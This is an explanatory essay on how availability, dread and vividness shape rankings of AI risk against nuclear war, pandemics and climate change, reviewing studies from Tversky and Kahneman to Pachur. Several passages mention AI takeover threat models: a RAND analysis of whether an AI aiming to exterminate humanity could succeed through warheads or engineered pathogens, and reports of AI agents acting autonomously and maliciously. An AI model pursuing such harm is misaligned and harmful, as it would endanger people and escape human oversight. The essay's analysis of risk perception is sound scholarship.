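# How availability, dread and vivid images affect the ranking of AI against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

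## What do availability and dread have to do with ranking catastrophes?

Governments, researchers and voters disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics or climate change deserves the most concern as a possible cause of global catastrophe. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s. People seldom start from statistics when they estimate how dangerous something is, and for the worst catastrophes no statistics exist. They rely a good deal on how easily examples come to mind and how frightening the danger feels.

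These habits are awkward to apply to AI because nobody has witnessed an AI catastrophe. People can picture nuclear war and pandemics from history, through the ruins of Hiroshima or the hospital wards of 2020, but to imagine an AI catastrophe they have to rely on arguments or fiction. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the columnist Neil Steinberg put the question to Google's chatbot Gemini. According to its answer, the scenarios people worry about generally do not resemble *The Terminator* or a sudden nuclear strike, though a nuclear strike was what had first come to Steinberg's mind. The answer gave abstractions instead, such as a machine that "neutralizes" whatever stands in the way of its goal, and Steinberg asked again how it would do that.

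People have drawn opposite conclusions from the lack of a precedent. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for work to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Some of the field's best-known researchers signed it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) objected in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that this ranked AI too high. They called extinction by a rogue superintelligence (an AI better than people at almost any mental task) a "purely hypothetical threat". Yudkowsky (2008) had argued in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that people may underestimate the risk of extinction in general because humanity has never experienced it.

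### Five ways to order the same hazards

Some of this disagreement is about what a ranking measures. A ranking can order hazards by probability, severity, expected loss (probability multiplied by severity), or how much people worry about them. It can also order them by priority for action, which depends on how bad each hazard is and what anyone can do about it.

The table shows three invented hazards, with numbers chosen to pull these orders apart.

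| Invented hazard | Chance this century | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | People who worry a lot | Expected deaths that the next $1 billion would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2 million | 1 million | 10% | 200,000 |
| B | 5% | 100 million | 5 million | 50% | 50,000 |
| C | 0.01% | 8 billion (everyone) | 800,000 | 30% | 80,000 |

People can rank the same three hazards, A, B and C, in five different orders without anyone making a mistake. From highest to lowest, the order is A, B, C by probability; C, B, A by severity; B, A, C by expected deaths; and B, C, A by how much people worry about them. Someone with a billion dollars to spend on saving as many lives as possible would rank them A, C, B. B comes last in that ranking even though it has the most expected deaths, perhaps because governments have already bought the cheap protection against it.

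Risk analysts have often ranked hazards by expected loss, multiplying probability by harm. Kasperson and colleagues (1988) pointed out that this assumes society should be indifferent between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance whenever their expected losses are equal. Most people's idea of risk also includes whether they chose the hazard, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could kill a great many people at once. A person who ranks C above A may therefore understand the arithmetic but reject it as a complete account of what matters.

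The ranking is also sensitive to the estimate for Hazard C, at the bottom of the table, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. If the true figure were 1 in 1,600, its expected deaths would equal those of B, and any higher chance would put it first. Nobody could use historical records to tell those two figures apart for an event that has never happened. Somebody has to estimate the chance by judgement, and ease of recall and fear can affect that judgement.

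Severity is also open to dispute. Extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Counting 100 billion such people as losses raises C's expected toll by 10 million, which again puts it at the top. Richards and colleagues warned that this kind of reasoning can rank extinction above every lesser disaster before anyone has looked at the evidence. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss. They compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that the possibility of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God.

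Their own complaint was about priority. Governments can pass only so many laws a year and have limited money and attention. They compared the problem to asteroids. A large strike is a known danger and has happened before, yet societies spend little on preventing another because the chance is low and other problems are more pressing. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, likewise read "global priority" as a claim that a problem is among the most important and urgent that humanity faces. On that reading, the Center for AI Safety's sentence is about what to do, and a reader could accept it while thinking an AI catastrophe much less probable than a nuclear war.

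### Availability, dread and vividness

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people estimate probabilities without data. They used the term "availability heuristic" for judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut is usually sensible, since common events tend to be easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. For instance, a driver who passes an overturned car feels for a while that an accident is more likely, although the road has not changed.

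Dread is the fright that a particular way of being harmed arouses, whatever its frequency. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of being eaten alive by a shark. A swimmer may know quite well that the drive to the beach was the more dangerous part of the day and still think only about the shark. (Risk researchers also use the word for a wider group of qualities that people tend to rate together.)

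Vividness is how detailed, easy to picture and emotionally gripping a description or image is, whether or not it is true. A police bulletin may simply record a burglary, while a neighbour describes the broken glass on the child's bed and the muddy prints up the stairs. People remember the neighbour's version better, so vividness increases availability. It can also increase dread. The three don't always occur together, though. For example, most people can easily recall somebody who slipped on a wet floor, but hardly anyone dreads it.

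Tversky and Kahneman's paper also discusses events that seem unlike anything before them, and for unprecedented catastrophes this discussion matters more than the example of the overturned car. They suggested that people set the past aside, make up a story leading from the present to the event, and judge the event's probability by how easily the story comes to mind. If they can think of no reasonable story, the event seems impossible or nearly so. If they can think of many, or of one that is especially compelling, it seems probable. Nuclear war was one of the paper's examples. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that many readers had noticed an accidental war seeming more likely after they watched a film about one. This was informed speculation at the end of a paper whose experiments dealt with things like counting words, and how well later experiments support it is a separate question. Still,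 the proposal would account for both complaints about AI.

### Two meanings of "concrete"

People who rank AI below nuclear war often say that nuclear war is more concrete. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long worked on nuclear strategy, called pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". The word "tangible" combines two properties that should be kept separate.

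A demonstrated hazard is concrete because its kind of harm has already occurred, even if never at the scale people fear. Past cases prove that the mechanism works and give some idea of the damage. A hazard can also be concrete because it is easy to picture, but that doesn't show whether it could happen or how much damage it would do.

Hiroshima gave nuclear war both a vivid image and a historical precedent, which may be why the two are so easy to confuse. Other catastrophes have only one. Conquest by killer robots is among the easiest catastrophes to picture, but it has never happened. The eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE did happen, but it was long before writing, and hardly anyone thinks of it. According to a view that Yudkowsky reports, it may have left only a few thousand people alive, which would make it the nearest humanity has come to extinction.

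The evidence on AI risk is more complicated than the word "hypothetical" suggests. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. The same article mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, which resemble, on a small scale, what some people fear. Whether those cases demonstrate the hazard depends on how similar two harms must be to count as the same kind. A misbehaving program does far less harm than the loss of a civilisation, but unlike a film, it provides some evidence about a mechanism.

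The comparison is also flawed because nuclear war and pandemics, like AI, have never been shown to cause human extinction. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities, and plagues have killed a large share of the people they reached, but humanity survived. A full nuclear war might not cause extinction either. Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND asked whether an AI that set out to exterminate humanity could succeed, and they concluded that launching all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would most likely leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. However, they thought that a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone. No past epidemic has shown this, so they had to rely on reasoning, much as people do with AI.

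Writers who doubt AI doom disagree even about nuclear war. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats nuclear war as the one real existential risk and the catastrophes people have feared since as imaginary successors to it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war alongside overpopulation and AI as another popular prediction of how industrial technology would end civilisation. Both can cite history, since nuclear bombs have exploded but have not caused an apocalypse.

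A person who ranks nuclear extinction above AI extinction because nuclear war is "real" is extrapolating from a smaller harm that has happened to a larger one that hasn't. That may be reasonable, since the physics of the bomb is well understood and warheads already exist. But the extrapolation needs its own argument, because a photograph of Hiroshima doesn't show that nuclear war could cause extinction.

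The hazards also overlap. In every route to extinction that the RAND team examined, AI acted through nuclear weapons, pathogens or a heated climate. Steinberg's jealous doorbell, too, killed people by calling in a nuclear strike. Someone who imagines an AI-designed plague may count it as a pandemic, which lowers AI's rank even though that person doesn't think AI is any less dangerous.

### Neglect and overrating

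The first of two rival hypotheses about AI, the neglect hypothesis, holds that people rank AI too low because they have no example to recall and find the argument hard to picture. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) uses the term "unavailability heuristic" for the general pattern, in which societies neglect rare catastrophes because nobody has an example to recall. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, applies the idea to AI and adds that false alarms come to mind easily, because people have seen many prophets wrongly announce the end of the world and have never seen it happen.

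The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, argues that governments have responded to climate change over forty years with the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars, but to the possible loss of control over AI with only a handful of underfunded institutes. The gap in effort is clear, but it doesn't show that psychology caused it, since climate change also had a head start of decades.

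According to the overrating hypothesis, people rank AI too high because fiction has given them a compelling story in place of evidence. Richards and colleagues opened their essay by calling the rise of a murderous superintelligence a well-known Hollywood plotline. Such objections had sharpened by September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already doing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the story. His charge differs from the one about Hollywood because a company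 can spread a fear for its own reasons, without any help from films.

If people underrate AI, we would expect those who have never followed the argument about its risks to rank it lower than those who have. People asked to name the greatest dangers without a list would think of war and disease first. A real accident would push AI up the ranking sharply, even if it killed few people and taught specialists nothing new. If people overrate AI, we would expect those who know the most science fiction to rank it highest. Their fears would resemble film plots in which a machine becomes conscious and attacks its makers, and would weaken when somebody asked them to explain, step by step, how that could happen.

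Both hypotheses predict that a gripping story about AI will raise people's concern, because on both, people judge a risk by how easily they can imagine it. A rise in concern after such a story therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis. They differ on whether the story moves concern towards the right level or past it. Both may even be true of the same person, who thinks a robot uprising fairly likely because films have shown so many, and who has never considered a gradual loss of control because no film has made it easy to picture.

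## How does ease of recall change judged probability?

In the availability heuristic, people search their memory for cases, notice how easily they come to mind, and treat that ease as a sign of frequency. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, someone who wonders how common divorce is in their town will probably think of couples they know who have split up. The more easily they think of such couples, the more common divorce seems.

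People can evidently tell how well a search of memory will go without carrying it out. Tversky and Kahneman showed students nine letters and gave them seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from the letters in two minutes. Over sixteen such problems, the average guesses correlated at 0.96 with the number of words students actually produced (1 would be a perfect correlation).

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration that ease of recall can mislead people concerns the position of letters in words. Words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, although a typical English text has about twice as many of the second kind. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often in first or third place. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters, and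 the typical estimate was that first place was twice as common. Offering money for accuracy in another version made no difference.

In a second task, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and twenty to less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

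The letter task is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Tversky and Kahneman chose their five letters from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place than in first. Someone who knew that most consonants are more common at the start of words could apply that rule to K and give the same wrong answer without any feeling of ease. Tversky and Kahneman also didn't measure how easily the words came to mind, because they thought the answer was obvious. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer revisited the letter task in 1998, and *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) cites them among researchers who have measured availability in different ways. Counting the examples a person finds in a minute, for instance, may not give the same result as timing the first one.

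The names task is better because it included a measure of recall, but it doesn't show whether the listeners relied on how easy recall felt or counted the names they could remember.

### The feeling of ease and the number of examples

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) separated ease of recall from the number of examples recalled in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked some people to recall six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which was easy, and others to recall twelve, which was hard. Everyone then rated their own assertiveness. The people who recalled twelve occasions rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, even though they had more examples to go by. They also rated themselves as less assertive than people who had just listed twelve occasions on which they were *un*assertive.

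Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a further experiment in which participants could blame their difficulty on distracting music, so they no longer treated it as evidence about themselves. They instead judged their assertiveness by how many examples they had recalled, and those with twelve examples rated themselves as more assertive than those with six.

*The availability heuristic revisited* reports a similar experiment in which 28 students judged how often something happens, rather than rating their own character. Their estimates were highest when they believed that something irrelevant in their surroundings was making recall harder, and lowest when they believed it was making recall easier. Presumably they reasoned that if examples came to mind despite a hindrance, there must be many of them.

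In a meta-analysis of research on ease of recall, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) compare the feeling of ease to the feeling of familiarity that people rely on to recognise something they have seen before. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, raises the possibility that Schwarz's original finding, like some of his other results, is difficult to replicate. The effect is therefore one plausible mechanism behind attitudes to AI, but its strength is uncertain.

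If it does carry over to catastrophes, it has an odd consequence. A person who has to think of ten ways in which AI could cause human extinction might struggle after the third and end up less worried than a person who had to think of only two. (A ready-made list tends to raise judged probability instead, which is known as the unpacking effect.)

### Judging what kills people

The most influential evidence on real dangers comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to compare pairs drawn from 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism to heart disease. Stroke killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members thought stroke was the more likely cause of death.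 On average, the students judged tornadoes deadlier than asthma, though asthma killed about twenty times as many people.

In another experiment, 74 students estimated how many people die from each cause per year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows some of the first group's estimates as geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very large guesses. The last column shows how many deaths from each cause the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported over 184 days of 1975.

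| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 | 47 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 | 94 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 | 15 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

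The students' estimates contain two kinds of error. The students overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so their estimates covered a much narrower range than the true frequencies. They also misjudged particular causes in ways that frequency doesn't explain. To isolate this second kind of error, Lichtenstein and colleagues drew a curve through all the estimates and looked at which causes lay above or below it. The estimate for homicide was about twice the value on the curve, and the estimate for diabetes was about a third of it.

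The textbook claim that people overestimate homicide often rests on this finding, which is easy to misread. The students estimated homicide deaths at less than half the true figure. They overestimated homicide only relative to other causes that killed about as many people.

Among the measures the researchers collected, newspaper coverage was the best single predictor of these errors, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups. The newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found much the same bias in a second newspaper. In a passage quoted in *Charting Death*, they reported about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. By Lichtenstein and colleagues' figures, disease killed about 92 times as many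 people as homicide.

News coverage is still out of proportion to what people die from. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* compared how major American newspapers covered fourteen risks from 1999 to 2020 and found far more coverage of sensational risks than of chronic illness. In Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from*, cancer accounts for 27 per cent of the deaths but 4 per cent of the coverage.

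Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. They told 30 students that memorable and well-publicised deaths seem more frequent than they are, and asked them not to let this influence their answers. These students did no better than people who weren't warned. In a second attempt, the researchers showed people the earlier mistakes and asked them to do better. Explaining the likely causes of the mistakes again made no difference. People who know about the bias apparently still don't know how far to correct for it.

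### The regression objection

A good part of the table could have come about without news coverage or any difference in vividness, because people who are unsure of a number tend to hedge towards a middling one. Suppose that one disease kills 10 people a year and another kills 100,000, and that people have only a vague idea of either number. On a scale where each step multiplies by ten, the midpoint is the geometric mean, 1,000. If people shift each estimate halfway to that midpoint on the same scale, they estimate 100 deaths for the rare disease and 10,000 for the common one, which overestimates the first and underestimates the second by a factor of ten.

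This is a form of regression to the mean, and it complicates the media explanation because sensational causes of death are often rare and undramatic ones are often common. People would overestimate deaths from botulism and tornadoes and underestimate deaths from heart disease even if they had no interest in drama.

The amount of flattening seems to depend on how much people know. Lichtenstein and colleagues found none when students compared the frequency of everyday English words. With occupations, it appeared only when one was about a thousand times as common as the other, and with causes of death, it began at about fifty to one. The researchers pointed out that availability could produce some of the flattening, since people tend to recall a similar number of examples from large and small categories. So the flattening neither refutes the availability heuristic nor provides good evidence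 for it.

The media explanation can be tested by comparing causes that kill the same number of people. Fire and drowning each killed 7,380 a year, so if hedging were the only source of error, the students should have given them the same estimate. Instead they estimated nearly twice as many deaths from fire as from drowning, and the newspaper had reported exactly twice as many. This is a single, unusually tidy pair, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the errors that remained after accounting for the flattening were very similar in the two groups of students, with a correlation of 0.91, so they weren't random.

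The objection is also weaker against a ranking than against the estimates themselves. In the worked example, the disease that kills 100,000 people still ranks as deadlier. If people pull all their estimates towards the middle by the same proportion, the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. Uniform hedging therefore can't explain why most people in both groups put accidents above stroke.

People can rank hazards in the wrong order when they are much less sure about one than another. Suppose they know that one disease kills 100 people a year but have no idea about a second, which kills 10. They might guess 1,000 for the second because it is a middling number, and so rank it above the first. This could easily happen with AI, since most people know far less about it than about car accidents or flu. A middling estimate for AI catastrophe might come from ignorance alone, and could be much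 too high or much too low.

### Deaths in the news and deaths among friends

Pachur re-examined the claim that people's errors mirror the media's, using two later studies that had collected both people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes of death. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) had questioned 45 people in Germany, and Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) 85 in Switzerland. Pachur sorted the causes into dramatic and undramatic ones, had 250 people rate how dramatic each was, and compared each cause's rank in the media and in people's estimates with its true rank.

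In all three countries, dramatic causes of death ranked too high in media coverage. People's estimates showed the same bias only in Lichtenstein and colleagues' American data. Across the three studies, the results were about seven times as probable if people's errors didn't differ between dramatic and undramatic causes as if they did. When Pachur added eight sets of estimates from studies that hadn't measured media coverage, the combined evidence was inconclusive, though ratings of how dramatic each cause was showed a small effect in the direction Lichtenstein and colleagues had found.

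The number of cases that people could recall from their own social circle did predict their estimates in all three studies. Once Pachur controlled for this number and for the true frequencies, media coverage predicted estimates only in the American data. Pachur concludes that people judge by the examples they can recall, but consider where each example came from and may discount those from the news. That would be sensible, because cases among friends and relatives followed the true frequencies somewhat better than media coverage did.

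Ranks show which causes people put above others but not by how much, so Pachur's method can miss errors that leave the order unchanged. Pachur also limits the conclusion to estimates of frequency. Media coverage may still affect how much people worry about a danger or how high it stands on the political agenda, and a ranking of catastrophes can measure either.

Above all, the 41 causes were nearly all things that people still died of. Many people know someone who died in the covid pandemic, but hardly anyone knows a victim of nuclear war, and nobody knows a victim of an AI catastrophe. People who know no victims might discount what they have seen on screen, as Pachur's account suggests, or rely on it because they have nothing else. The nearest case in the original list is smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949. The two groups of students estimated that it caused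 88 and 37 deaths a year. Those estimates might reflect the disease's terrible history, or further hedging by students who were reluctant to write down a zero.

### Events that nobody has experienced

People can also judge by how easily they construct examples, without remembering any. Tversky and Kahneman asked how many different committees a group of ten people could form. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, because each choice of two people leaves a different group of eight. But pairs are much easier to picture than overlapping groups of eight, and people's estimates fell as the committees got larger.

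Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this with future events. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its win-loss record did not differ.

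Some of Carroll's students also had to explain how the imagined event came about, but this did not make them judge it any more likely than imagining it alone did. Earlier researchers had thought that imagining an outcome made people expect it more because they worked out reasons for it. Carroll's result suggests that picturing the outcome may be enough. If so, a film could make an AI catastrophe seem more likely without explaining how it would happen. However, both of Carroll's events were ordinary ones with two familiar outcomes, so the result may not apply to the end of civilisation.

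Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found a similar effect in an experiment on less ordinary events. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Householders who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues describe these results in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reprinted 2012), and then ask what happens when the event is hard to imagine.

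One experiment used an invented disease. Some people learned of symptoms that were easy to imagine and others of symptoms that were hard to imagine, and some people in each group then tried to picture themselves having the disease. Trying to picture it made them think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to imagine, and less likely if the symptoms were hard to imagine. The people who struggled seem to have treated their difficulty as evidence about the disease, much as Schwarz's participants treated the effort of finding twelve examples as evidence about themselves.

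More recent work on real diseases suggests that the effect also varies from person to person. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* lists a study by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues in which imagining a personalised scenario selectively raised older adults' perceived risk of viral transmission. In another study, the same group paired facts with imagined consequences and people's perception of pandemic risk became more accurate, so making a danger easier to picture can correct a judgement as well as distort it.

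None of these experiments asked people to imagine an AI catastrophe, but Sherman and colleagues' result suggests that doing so could make one seem either more or less likely. An army of robots is easy to picture, so imagining one may make a catastrophe seem more likely. But someone who struggles to picture a machine "neutralizing" obstacles to its goal (the term in Gemini's response to Steinberg) may end up less worried than before, even without finding a flaw in the argument.

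## What makes a hazard dreaded, and where does AI fall?

Ease of recall can't explain every ranking, because people sometimes rank a hazard as the worst while believing that it kills hardly anyone. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked members of the League of Women Voters and college students how many Americans would die from each of 30 activities and technologies in an average year. Both groups gave nuclear power the lowest estimate, yet ranked it as the riskiest. When asked about a disastrous year instead, almost 40 per cent expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people.

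So these people's fear of nuclear power didn't come from overestimating how often it kills. By "risk" they meant more than the usual number of deaths, and psychologists developed the psychometric paradigm to find out what else they meant. In this method, people rate many hazards on many qualities, and researchers use statistics to reduce the ratings to a few underlying factors.

### How to draw a map of hazards

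In the founding study, *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978), 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon judged 30 hazards, including handguns, nuclear power, skiing and food colouring. They ordered the hazards by risk, gave the least risky a 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. They also rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction".

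The researchers then averaged the ratings across participants and looked for qualities whose ratings rose and fell together across hazards. For example, if people thought science understood a hazard poorly, they usually thought those exposed to it understood it poorly too. Factor analysis replaces a group of correlated ratings with a single score, called a factor. Each quality has a loading between −1 and 1, which shows how closely it follows the factor. Two factors captured 80 per cent of the variation in the nine averaged ratings, so the researchers could plot each hazard as a point on a map with two axes.

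The table shows the 1978 loadings beside those from *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), a replication based on a 2013 online survey of 75 Americans.

| A high rating means the risk is | 1978, factor 1 | 1978, factor 2 | 2013, factor 1 | 2013, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
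| Not known to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old and familiar | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Likely to kill many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Researchers now call factor 1 the unknown factor, because new, delayed and poorly understood hazards score high on it. Factor 2 is the dread factor, which combines fright with mass death, fatality and lack of control. The 2013 columns fit these names fairly well, but the 1978 columns don't. In the original study, dread ratings correlated slightly more strongly with factor 1 than with factor 2.

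Later American studies, which covered 90 hazards and 18 qualities, divided the qualities into factors more cleanly. According to *Risk Perception in Poland*, dread was the stronger of the two main factors, and a third, weaker factor reflected how many people were exposed.

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made the method famous with a map of 81 hazards. Nuclear war was near the far end of the dread axis, but people didn't consider it especially unknown. Genetic engineering, then quite new, was among the most unknown. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both factors. The further a hazard lay along the dread axis, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted governments to regulate it. The unknown factor had much less influence.

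Slovic also compared how different groups ranked the original 30 hazards. League members and students put nuclear power first, while 15 professional risk assessors put it twentieth. The professionals ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them twenty-second. The professionals' ranking closely followed annual deaths. The ratings can't show whether that made it the better ranking, because the answer depends on whether dread is a legitimate reason to give a hazard priority.

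Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, questioned what this comparison shows about experts. The 15 professionals assessed risks for a living but could hardly have had specialist knowledge of everything from surgery to pesticides. Later studies asked specialists about risks in their own fields. Nuclear specialists rated the risks of nuclear power far lower than the public did, but they rated the risk from radon, a natural radioactive gas, about as high as the public did. Food specialists also gave low ratings to some risks they were responsible for and agreed with the public about others. The gap over nuclear power therefore seems real, but it may partly reflect experts' confidence in what they manage rather than a general habit of judging risks by the number of deaths.

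### Judging by good and bad feelings

The psychometric paradigm shows which qualities go with high perceived risk, but not how people judge risk. According to one proposal, the affect heuristic, people judge a thing's risks and benefits by whether they feel good or bad about it. Someone who dislikes pesticides will tend to think them both dangerous and of little use, although these are separate questions. One might even expect dangerous technologies to be unusually useful, since people would be unlikely to tolerate them otherwise.

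Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested the proposal in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. When students had to answer quickly, their tendency to pair high risk with low benefit became stronger, as expected if people rely on feeling when they have no time to think. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. People who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risk, even though they had read nothing about the risk.

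Not every study finds this pattern. Across their 30 hazards, Fischhoff and colleagues found little relationship between average risk and average benefit, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found practically none. In the 2013 study, however, one group judged the risks and another the benefits, so no one person's feeling about a hazard could have linked the two ratings.

### When the odds stop mattering

Strong feelings may also make people less sensitive to probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical loss of $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance of loss was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. Other people, who imagined a painful but harmless electric shock, would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance.

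In both cases the danger became 99 times as likely. The amount people would pay to avoid it rose eighteenfold for losing the cash but by less than half for the shock. They were apparently paying to remove the possibility of a shock, and its probability made little difference.

The experiment doesn't prove that fear was responsible. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) pointed out in *Valuing Money and Things* that people can calculate 1 per cent of $20 but not 1 per cent of a shock. They found that people were also less sensitive to probability when the outcome was an ordinary object rather than money. On this account, people neglect probability because they can't value the outcome in money, even if it doesn't frighten them. Either explanation could apply to human extinction, which is frightening and very hard to value in money.

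The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this pattern probability neglect in a 2002 article of that title. People react to how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is. Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the description was plain, the median rose from $25 for a risk of one in a million to $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. When the description called the cancer gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both risks. The experiment was small, but it kept the type of harm constant while varying how vividly it was described.

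Even in the plain version, a tenfold increase in risk raised the price only fourfold. People find very small probabilities hard to tell apart, whatever they feel about the outcome. Sjöberg goes further and argues that once a danger's probability passes a fairly low threshold, people judge it mainly by the severity of its consequences. Someone who did this consistently would rank extinction as the top hazard whether its chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10.

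### Road deaths after 11 September

The best-known evidence that dread changes what people do comes from American roads after hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001. Unlike prices for imaginary shocks, it is based on real behaviour. In the following months, Americans flew less and some drove instead, although driving is far more dangerous per mile.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes after the September 11 attacks with the usual numbers for the same months in earlier years. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he estimated about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of passengers killed on the four planes. A 2006 follow-up, *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, put the number at about 1,500 over twelve months.

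Other researchers have reached quite different figures. In *Driving Fatalities After 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) adjusted for weather, road conditions and existing trends, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all. But in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) found no unusual rise in driving nationwide. Fatal crashes had increased mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, where more drivers were impaired by drink or drugs. They suggested that crashes rose because stress made people drive worse, not because fear of flying made them drive more.

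In *9/11, Act II*, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied by comparing individual states. Driving had increased most in states close to New York and in states with many highways and cars, and road deaths had risen more in the states where driving had increased more.

The estimates vary so much partly because about 42,000 Americans died on the roads each year. An extra 1,500 deaths is less than 4 per cent of that, so a small change in the assumed normal number of deaths can greatly enlarge the effect or remove it. Fear was also not the only reason people flew less, since security queues had become longer and the economy was weak. Some people probably drove instead of flying, but how many died as a result remains uncertain.

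How people respond to a dreaded hazard also depends on their alternatives. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for a while. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found no matching rise in road traffic or fatal crashes.

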